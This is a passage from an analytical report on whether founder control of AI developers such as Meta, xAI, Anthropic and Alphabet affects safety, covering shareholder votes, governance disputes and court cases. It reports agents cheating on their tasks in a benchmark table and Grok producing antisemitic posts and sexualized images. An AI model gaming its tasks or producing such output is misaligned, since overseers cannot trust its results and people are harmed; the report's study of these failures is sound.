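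Index funds are therefore most likely to favor caution when the danger falls on businesses, as with cyberattacks. A catastrophe that killed millions of people would also hurt most companies, so a fund would have some reason to prevent it. But the fund would consider only the lost profits, not the deaths themselves, and share prices could not reflect the harm of human extinction because no stock market would remain.

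### How outside shareholders voted on AI

Shareholder proposals for more oversight of AI failed by wide margins in 2026. Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026) reports that four American companies faced eight AI proposals that season, and calls AI the most reliably defeated theme on the largest companies' ballots. A proposal at IBM for a report on AI bias got 2.4% of the vote.

At Meta, a proposal for a report on the oversight of data used in AI got about 10%, as Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* reported. But that figure includes Mark Zuckerberg's votes. If a controlling shareholder has a fraction *c* of the votes and opposes a proposal that gets a fraction *s* of the total, its support among everyone else is:

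**s / (1 − c)**

Zuckerberg has 60.6% of Meta's votes, so outside shareholders have 39.4%. If he voted against a proposal and it still got 30% support overall, about 76% of the outside votes (0.30 / 0.394) would have backed it.

The table applies this calculation to several votes at Meta, assuming that Zuckerberg had 60.6% each time. The two earlier results come from *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*, pages in a database run by PRI, a network of investors.

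| Proposal at Meta | Support overall | Estimated support among outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data oversight, 2026 | About 10% | About 25% |
| Report on AI data oversight, earlier vote | 9.9% | About 25% |
| Publish results by share class, earlier vote | 17.1% | About 43% |
| One vote per share, 2026 | About 26% | About 66% |
| Annual vote on executive pay, 2026 | About 27% | About 69% |

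Zuckerberg can't have voted for any of these proposals, because his votes alone would have passed them. These estimates of outside support are probably a little low, since some outside shareholders don't vote. If outside shareholders cast only 85% of their votes in 2026, about 28% of those votes would have supported the AI report and about 73% would have supported one vote per share.

Meta's outside shareholders seem much more interested in gaining power over the company than in getting a report on its use of data. About three quarters of their votes did not support the AI proposal, so Zuckerberg's opposition wasn't the only reason it failed. IBM's AI proposal did even worse, even though IBM has no controlling shareholder.

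The results at Alphabet look similar. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found that governance proposals were the most popular at both Alphabet and Meta. Shareholders at each company voted on a plan to change its unequal share structure. At Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin had about 52% of the votes in 2025, a proposal they opposed would need 62.5% of the outside votes to reach 30% overall.

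These votes are weak evidence of how investors would treat a dangerous model. The Meta proposal was about the improper use of outside data, including the risks to public welfare, and none of the ten shareholder proposals at that meeting dealt with testing or releasing a frontier model. A shareholder who wants the company to be careful could also vote against a report because it seemed redundant. Some proposals never reach a vote. Amazon tried to exclude seven from its 2026 ballot, and shareholders voted on none of them.

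Still, the shareholder votes at Meta fit poorly with the idea that founder control protects safety from investors. Roughly a quarter of the outside votes favored more oversight of AI data, and the founder voted against it.

### What pension funds asked of SpaceX

Public pension funds come close to the investors Condon and Gordon had in mind. On May 13, 2026, officials responsible for New York State's pension fund, New York City's five pension systems and CalPERS, California's fund for public employees, wrote to SpaceX about its plans for going public. Together the funds managed more than $1 trillion, much of it in investments that track the whole US stock market, so they expected to become SpaceX shareholders automatically once it joined the main indexes.

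*Letter to SpaceX re* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) contains six requests from officials. None mentions AI safety, but several could have affected how SpaceX makes decisions about xAI's models.

| Request | How it could have affected AI safety |
|---|---|
| One vote per share, or an end to the extra votes within seven years | Other shareholders could eventually replace directors who tolerated a reckless release |
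| No rule that Elon Musk must consent to his own removal | Directors could dismiss him over a release |
| A mostly independent board and key committees, with separate people as chair and chief executive | Directors could question his plans more freely |
| No compulsory arbitration of shareholders' claims | Investors could sue together in open court over misleading statements about safety |
| No requirement to own 3% of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf | More shareholders could challenge a failure of oversight |
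| Approval by independent directors and outside shareholders for large deals with Musk's other companies | Outsiders could block a deal that moved AI technology between his companies |

The officials discussed safety only in passing. They listed litigation over the safety of Tesla's Autopilot driving software among several legal disputes that they thought reflected on Musk's companies. They mentioned xAI as one of the businesses competing for his attention and as the subject of a deal between two companies he controlled. They also objected that no independent committee had approved stock awards that reportedly depended on a $7.5 trillion valuation and a Mars colony of one million people, but they didn't suggest that these targets might encourage Musk to take risks with AI.

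The officials may have kept to governance because their legal duty is to protect pensions. Funds with different views can also more easily support a request about voting rights than one about when to release a model. But the officials had an obvious opportunity to ask a company that owned a frontier developer for safety commitments and didn't take it, so a fund with a financial reason to worry about AI may not act on it.

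The CII's letter to SpaceX, which 16 of its members joined, also focused on voting rights, board independence and Texas law, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Council of Institutional Investors Warns of SpaceX Governance Risk*.

SpaceX published its prospectus a week after the pension officials wrote. Tully (2026) found in *SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* that it still contained every provision they had objected to. At the expected valuation, a shareholder would need about $45 billion of stock to sue the directors on the company's behalf, and probably only Musk had that much. Investors bought the shares anyway. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension barred itself and its outside managers from investing in SpaceX. An index fund can't easily do that, because it has to buy whatever the index contains.

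## What controlling founders have done with their power

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI have made decisions about AI for years, and no other shareholder could outvote them. Their records are the most direct evidence about founder control. But a company's decision counts as evidence about its founder only if documents, the founder's statements or credible reporting connect the founder to it.

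### Meta's chatbots for teenagers

In 2023, contestants at the hacker conference Defcon tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was the hardest to provoke but also duller than its rivals. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Meta loosened its rules and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

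Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes several senior employees' objections, recorded in emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions.

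The table sets out the positions that these two accounts attribute to Zuckerberg, with the kind of evidence for each.

| Date | Zuckerberg's reported position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The chatbots were too cautious | People who knew what product managers had told staff |
| February 2024 | Block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and stop adults from using under-18 personas for romance | A message from an employee relaying his view |
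| February 20, 2024 | Make the rules less restrictive than staff proposed, and let adults have "racier" conversations | A summary of a meeting |
| By March 2024 | No parental controls for turning the chatbots off | Messages between two employees |
| 2024 | No rule limiting companion chatbots to older teenagers | People familiar with the discussions |
| Late 2024 | Bar registered teenage accounts from chatbots that other users had created | Employees and documents from the time |

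Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that New Mexico cited. The evidence about parental controls is the most indirect, because it comes from an employee's account that the leaders of the generative AI group cited a "Mark decision" as their reason for refusing. Managers have a motive to end an argument by invoking a founder whom nobody can overrule. Even if these leaders exaggerated his view, his authority still settled the matter.

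Meta's spokesman said New Mexico had chosen documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 romantic characters. That is a fair description of the first February message, but according to the meeting summary from the same month, Zuckerberg asked for looser rules than his staff wanted. Meta also denied to The Wall Street Journal that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

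In early 2025, the newspaper's reporters found that Meta's main assistant would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta called the tests manipulative but blocked minors' accounts from such role-play. Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published a letter in which senators told Zuckerberg they were appalled. That August, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said this had been an error.

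Meta then adopted much of what its safety staff had wanted. In October 2025, it announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters (Mosseri and Wang, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025). Zuckerberg had reportedly rejected such controls about a year and a half earlier. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until it had built a new version (Reuters, *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*, 2026).

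Journalists and politicians seem to have caused most of these changes. Neither The Wall Street Journal nor Reuters mentions any intervention by Meta's directors or shareholders. But the staff won the late-2024 restriction through a long campaign in which they recruited more senior executives to persuade Zuckerberg. People who disagreed with him had to convince him or wait for outsiders to find out.

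Any chief executive could have overruled the safety staff this way. Zuckerberg's voting control mattered because it left the objectors with no one above him to appeal to, not even the board.

New Mexico eventually won $942 million in the lawsuit that exposed these messages, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The claims described in that document are about the design of Facebook and Instagram and Meta's statements about their safety, so the judgment isn't a finding about the chatbots. Meta also agreed to pay up to about $18 billion in a settlement with most states. The terms listed in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) include time limits, notifications and age checks, but don't cover AI companions.

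### Meta's model weights

Zuckerberg has argued under his own name both for releasing model weights and for being more careful about releasing them. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that June to ask how the company had assessed the risk of misuse. A month later, Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 and build products with it.

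In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them, and that openness would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. He also acknowledged a business reason. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving models away did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company that sold access to them.

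That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool from an early Llama model. Meta replied that its license prohibited military use and that it had not authorized the researchers, but it could no longer recall the weights.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a memo on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open source later versions. Zuckerberg's caution was consistent with what he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024, that Meta might stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed qualitatively.

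The new policy also suited Meta commercially, because the company was spending far more on its models by 2025 and competitors could study and build on anything it gave away. Public evidence doesn't show how much of the change came from concern about safety. Critics of open weights might welcome the policy, but they can't be sure it will last, since the same person could reverse it.

### Spending through falls in the share price

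Meta's investors have objected more loudly to the cost of AI than to its dangers. In October 2022, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by a fifth and reduce annual capital spending to $25 billion. Two days later, Meta forecast capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023, much of it for AI computing. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

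Investors could not outvote Zuckerberg, but he still had reasons to care about the share price, and he made some concessions. He laid off 11,000 employees that November, and by February, Meta had lowered its spending forecast to between $30 billion and $33 billion.

Zuckerberg was less accommodating to investors once the AI race had begun in earnest. Meta's shares fell by about 10% in April 2024 after he told investors that its new AI products would take years to make money. They fell by 11% in October 2025, when the company forecast at least $70 billion of capital spending for the year and a larger increase for the next. A month earlier, he had said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk.

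Increasing the computing budget is not by itself a safety decision, but it lets Meta train larger models. If outside shareholders had controlled that budget, they would probably have slowed Meta down in 2022, 2024 and 2025, for reasons unrelated to safety, but Zuckerberg's control prevented this. Their reluctance counts against the claim that investors always want AI companies to move faster, though investors' willingness to accept high spending depends on results. In January 2026, Meta forecast as much as $135 billion of capital spending for the year, and its shares rose by about 10% because its revenue was growing strongly.

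### Musk and Grok's politics

Musk has publicly pressed xAI to change Grok's answers. In June 2025, the chatbot told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and said Grok was "parroting legacy media". He wrote that he was working on it, and on July 4 he announced that xAI had improved the chatbot significantly.

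Over the next few days, xAI published new instructions for Grok to treat the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support with evidence. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts irresponsible and dangerous. A Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's output over other insults.

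xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. Musk said Grok had been too willing to obey its users. A few days later, the company apologized for "horrific behavior" and gave a different explanation. It blamed an update to the software around the model, which had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok imitate extremist posts on X. The update had restored old instructions that told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct.

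Musk publicly demanded different political answers, but no public record shows that he wrote or approved the instructions that caused the failure. He can reasonably be held responsible for the direction of the changes. The evidence doesn't show whether he also cut short any testing.

Musk's views also shaped Grok 4's answers in a less direct way. After the model's release on July 9, researchers noticed that when they asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, nobody had told the model to do this. It had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, and had then looked for what the company or Musk might think. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this.

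xAI's leaders have also denied that Musk was behind an earlier change that appeared to serve his interests. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI, and said the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "Elon was not involved at any point". An employee may have been trying to please the founder without asking him. That is a risk in any company, but it is probably greater where nobody can dismiss the founder.

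### The sexualized images

Reporters have tied Musk more closely to Grok's sexual content. ForkLog reported that after he left his government post in May 2025, he began visiting xAI's office regularly and pressed staff to make the chatbot more popular, using a new measure of how many seconds people spent on it. *The Washington Post* interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, and reported that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

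Few people at xAI worked on preventing such harm. For most of 2025, its AI safety team had two or three members, compared with several dozen at OpenAI and other competitors, according to heise online's *Media report*. Herald Business put the team at about six in late 2025 and reported that it later shrank. The figures may cover different people or dates, but either is very small for a company with xAI's resources.

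Before the scandal began, Musk reportedly told staff at a meeting that he was "really unhappy" about the restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* links the meeting to the departure of three safety employees. None of the three is known to have said publicly that they left because of the meeting.

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs that others had posted. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Masnick and Bode note that he called it "perfect" and argue that he drew far more attention to what the tool could do. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in the following days, including roughly 23,000 of children. O'Shei (2026), in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails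 in Grok*, reports that this estimate covers about ten days, which is more than three images per second on average.

Regulators and governments in several countries objected, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Musk warned that anyone who used it to make illegal content would suffer consequences, and accused British officials of looking for an excuse for censorship. He later said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated.

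xAI tightened the rules in stages. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January, X's safety team said it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, in a statement that PBS broadcast. On January 16, California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing the illegal material, as the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) records.

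The correction was incomplete. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform in June. xAI's owner, SpaceX, went public the same month. The scandal may have affected the share price, but it did not stop the company from raising the money it wanted.

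Several former employees say the problem went beyond one feature. According to The Decoder, one told *The Verge* that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported that Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders about safety. The former employees' accounts agree with one another and with much of what Musk has said in public, though former employees can have grievances and no court has ruled on Kim's claims.

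Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, according to Fortune's *X-odus* (2026). Frustration with xAI's failure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the departures, so their number doesn't show how many people resigned over safety. The departures left Musk with fewer longtime colleagues who could argue with him.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026, and AP covered both cases in *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). On December 1, New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as xAI, X and SpaceX, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants about Grok, as Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports. It is asking for $5,000 for each willful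 violation and for the defendants' profits. If the defendants have to hand over internal messages, as Meta did, those messages may show much more clearly what Musk decided.

### Anthropic before its founders had extra votes

Anthropic's founders did not hold a majority of shareholder votes until November 2026. Their decisions before then are evidence of their judgment, but not of how they behave when the Class F share protects them.

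The founders' best-known act of restraint was Anthropic's decision in 2022 not to release the first version of Claude. The company trained the model that spring and used it for safety research instead. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it didn't want to speed up AI progress by demonstrating what such a model could do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when it judged that the gap between its model and those already public had narrowed.

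Because of the delay, Anthropic probably lost a chance to lead the consumer chatbot market, although nobody can know whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. No objection from its investors or directors has become public. Dario Amodei later called the decision a "one-off", so it is weak evidence of what he would do with a model that was ahead of its rivals today. The delay also did little to postpone the race, which began as soon as a competitor released a similar product.

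Anthropic has loosened its safety policy several times since publishing it in September 2023. The first version committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, called the October 2024 revision a step backwards because it replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just as it was about to apply.

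The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate protections. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that a unilateral pause would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, who had seen a draft, worried that danger could now rise gradually without setting off an alarm. The new policy instead committed Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safety measures.

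Kaplan's argument has some force. If Anthropic had stopped while its rivals continued, the pause might have reduced the influence of its safety research without making anyone safer. It may also be better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it. But the founders knew about competition when they made the promise in 2023, and a binding commitment is meant to hold even when keeping it becomes difficult. The board approved the change before directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust held a majority, so its approval doesn't show whether a body charged with protecting the mission would have objected.

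Anthropic also made sacrifices for safety in the same period when it refused the Pentagon's demand and delayed its next model for six weeks in the fall. Across these decisions and the policy changes, the company's leaders were willing to make particular sacrifices they had chosen, but not to be bound in advance to others.

A fair comparison of Anthropic with Meta and xAI has to account for how the public learned about each company. A state government forced Meta to hand over employees' messages, and former xAI employees have spoken to several newspapers. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's decisions comes from its own documents and from interviews its leaders chose to give. If Anthropic's safety staff lost arguments with the founders, any emails showing this remain private.

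### Page and Brin at Alphabet

No public evidence shows that Larry Page or Sergey Brin decided whether to release, delay or restrict a particular frontier model, though some evidence suggests that they took part in wider debates about safety.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. *The New York Times* reported that Brin told staff he had discussed the contract extensively with Page and Sundar Pichai. Brin thought it was better for peace if the world's militaries worked with international companies like Google as well as with nationalistic defense contractors. Google nevertheless decided not to renew the contract. Pichai then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

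Google removed those two prohibitions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch and some Google employees objected. Neither the announcement nor the reporting connects Page or Brin to the decision, so it should not be counted as an example of founder control, even though they could have elected directors who would oppose it.

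Brin did try to influence Google's products later that month. In a memo to staff who worked on Gemini, he urged them to come to the office every weekday and said 60 hours a week was ideal for productivity. He wrote that the final race to artificial general intelligence was under way. He also complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters" and that the company couldn't keep building "nanny products". It isn't clear which filters he meant or whether anyone removed them as a result.

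Brin's memo resembles Zuckerberg's reported complaint that Meta's chatbots were too cautious. Brin was not an executive when he sent the memo, so Gemini's managers were formally free to disagree with him.

### Safety ratings and control

Independent ratings can be used to compare developers without relying on a few well-known incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

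Governance scores varied more than scores for technical measures. The median was 20%, while combining the best practices from across the group would score 75%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and most companies left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

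SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did the work, had published an earlier set of ratings in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for winter 2025, published the same month as the framework study, graded practices and public disclosures as well as written policies. The security startup Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) and recorded how often they cheated on their tasks.

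| Developer | Who held control when the ratings appeared | Safety index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No controlling shareholder until November 2026 | C+ | 35% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation | C+ | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin together, with a hired chief executive | C | 20% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon); 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
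| Meta | Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive | D | 22% | — |
| xAI | Musk, who is also chief executive | D | 18% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers without founder control at the time, came first and second in both company ratings. In the safety index, the two companies whose controlling founder is also chief executive came last. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 before its founders received the Class F share, so the model's cheating rate also predates the share.

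Five companies are too few to rule out chance. If the rankings had nothing to do with control, the two companies without founder control would still take the top two places one time in ten. The ratings also aren't independent tests, because they cover the same companies and often the same policies. Including other developers weakens the pattern further, since the lowest grade in the safety index, a D−, went to the Chinese company Alibaba, where no founder holds a majority of the votes.

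The five developers also differ in many ways other than who controls them:

- Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. They would probably have written a more detailed safety policy under almost any share structure.
- Meta and xAI both connect their chatbots to large social networks. This gives them a strong reason to maximize the time people spend with the chatbots, and lets harmful output spread quickly.
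- Both companies were also trying to catch up with the leaders, which makes delays harder to accept.
- Anthropic and OpenAI sell much of their output to businesses, which may refuse to buy from a careless supplier.

The founder's character could also explain why high-vote shares and weak safety practices go together. A founder who dislikes restraint will want high-vote shares and may also want a small safety team. Taking away the votes might make such a founder easier to replace, but it would not make him or her more careful.

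Ratings of written policies are also limited because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company may not do what its policy promises. A company can also earn a good score for a detailed policy and then change it when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did two months after the study. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, so companies also have a legal reason to promise less than they do in practice.

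Gray Swan's tests avoid this problem by measuring what models do, but the results can vary widely under the same owners. The two Gemini models' cheating rates are 54.8 percentage points apart, a larger gap than the one between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate of all. Page and Brin's votes can't explain a gap between two Google models. How engineers trained each model probably matters far more to this result than who elects the board.

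Researchers could learn more by following one developer as its control changes while its leaders and products stay much the same. Anthropic is now the closest case, because the same founders ran it for more than five years without a majority of the votes. Researchers could compare how often it delays models, weakens its policy or overrides its safety staff before and after November 2026. But it would be hard to separate the effect of the founders' votes from the effects of growing competition and the arrival of public shareholders.

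## Can a controlling founder be overruled or removed?

Mark Zuckerberg can replace any director who tries to dismiss him, and nobody can remove Elon Musk from SpaceX without his consent. But directors, courts, employees, lenders and governments have all forced powerful founders to back down or leave. They have rarely done so over safety.

### OpenAI's directors in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members and full legal control of the company. Three worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Neither Altman nor the investors had votes to elect directors.

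On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Sutskever had sent the other three a long memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another, but the staff did not see it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

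Brockman resigned that evening. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, as a temporary replacement. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. By Monday evening, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

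The directors agreed late on Tuesday to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the events.

Nobody had outvoted the directors who dismissed Altman. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the others who had supported the dismissal held three of the four remaining board seats. The law firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

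But OpenAI's directors had no way to keep the company running without Sam Altman. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had rights to its technology and had offered its staff jobs, so most of the company could have moved there within weeks. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", but the directors eventually chose not to let that happen.

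As Stokel-Walker notes, the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about AI safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Both accounts could be right, because directors can't supervise safety if they can't believe their chief executive. But the directors never told employees about a specific danger, and they probably lost potential support by asking 770 people to accept the decision without evidence.

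Altman needed four days and the support of nearly the whole staff to reverse his dismissal, while Zuckerberg could replace Meta's directors by written consent and have the new ones reappoint him. Colvin (2016) made the same point in *Mark Zuckerberg Makes a Power Grab at Facebook*, writing that the board couldn't fire a chief executive who could fire the board. The public would still learn from a dismissal that directors with inside information had lost confidence in the founder, which could be a valuable warning before a dangerous release.

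In 2018, the directors of the broadcaster CBS tried to end Shari Redstone's voting control. Her family company held about 80% of the votes with about 10% of the equity, and the directors feared she would force a merger with Viacom, which her family also controlled. They planned to give every shareholder new voting shares, which would have cut the family's share of the votes to about 17%. In response, Redstone used her majority to rewrite the bylaws so that such a step needed approval from 90% of the directors. The two sides settled that September, the directors gave up the plan, and the companies merged the following year.

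### What a controlling shareholder owes the others

Outside shareholders who can't outvote a founder can sue. Controlling shareholders may generally vote as they like, but may not use their control to take something of value from the other shareholders. When a controller was on both sides of a deal, Delaware courts traditionally required the defendants to prove that both the negotiations and the price were fair, a test called entire fairness.

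This test rarely applies to a reckless release, because such a release affects all shareholders alike. People the model injures have no claim under a controller's duties to shareholders. They can sue the company, but usually only after they are harmed.

The shareholder claim that comes closest to public safety is that directors breached their duty of loyalty by knowingly failing to monitor a risk central to the business. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, New York State's pension fund and another fund brought such a claim. A Delaware judge let it proceed in 2021, partly because Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

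Directors of an AI developer could face a similar claim if they ignored the dangers of its models. The directors would probably win if they had received regular reports on those dangers and decided to accept the risk.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders settled a suit of this kind for $190 million, on the second day of a trial over Facebook's handling of users' data. The shareholders had sought about $8 billion. The money was for Meta, in which Zuckerberg is the largest individual shareholder, rather than for the users whose privacy the complaint concerned.

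### Delaware's 2025 law

In January 2024, a Delaware judge canceled Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. Musk moved SpaceX's legal home to Texas within weeks, and Tesla followed. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, but the state had already changed its law to discourage other companies from leaving.

Delaware's SB 21, passed in March 2025, made it easier for controllers to protect their deals from lawsuits. Previously, a controller who wanted judges to defer to a deal needed approval from both an independent committee and the outside shareholders. Now either is enough, unless the controller is buying out the other shareholders, which still requires both. Courts cannot award damages over a deal that qualifies, or order anyone to stop or change it (Skadden, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, 2026).

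A committee must still act in good faith and without gross negligence. But the law makes its members' independence harder to challenge by presuming that a listed company's directors are independent if the board has classified them that way under stock-exchange rules. Showing that a controller elected them isn't enough to overcome that presumption.

The law also limits which company records shareholders can demand, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026). Shareholders can usually get minutes and board papers but not executives' emails, so safety failures could be harder to prove. Most of the evidence about Zuckerberg's decisions on chatbots for teenagers came from employees' messages that New Mexico obtained through its lawsuit against Meta.

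Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the law in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that the law unconstitutionally limited the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate cases, and wiped out claims that shareholders already had. The state's Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, so the law also covers older deals, except those challenged in court by February 17, 2025.

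Clearway's lawyers said the law set out how courts should judge shareholders' claims and didn't eliminate them, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026). That is formally true, but in practice shareholders must now show that something was wrong with the committee before a judge will consider whether the deal was fair.

Supporters of the law can cite the case of Oracle founder Larry Ellison. Shareholders accused him of making Oracle overpay for NetSuite, in which he had a large stake. Renta counts him among the new law's beneficiaries, but also reports that he won after more than five years, a full trial and an appeal. A controller who had done nothing wrong could therefore spend years in court. Under the new law, approval by a properly independent committee might have ended the case much earlier.

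### Meta's two plans for non-voting shares

Meta, then called Facebook, first tried to issue non-voting shares in April 2016, planning to give shareholders two for each share they held. Zuckerberg and his wife had pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook wealth, and he said the plan would let him do this while keeping "founder control", according to Colvin. He had about 60% of the votes, so the shareholder vote that June was a formality.

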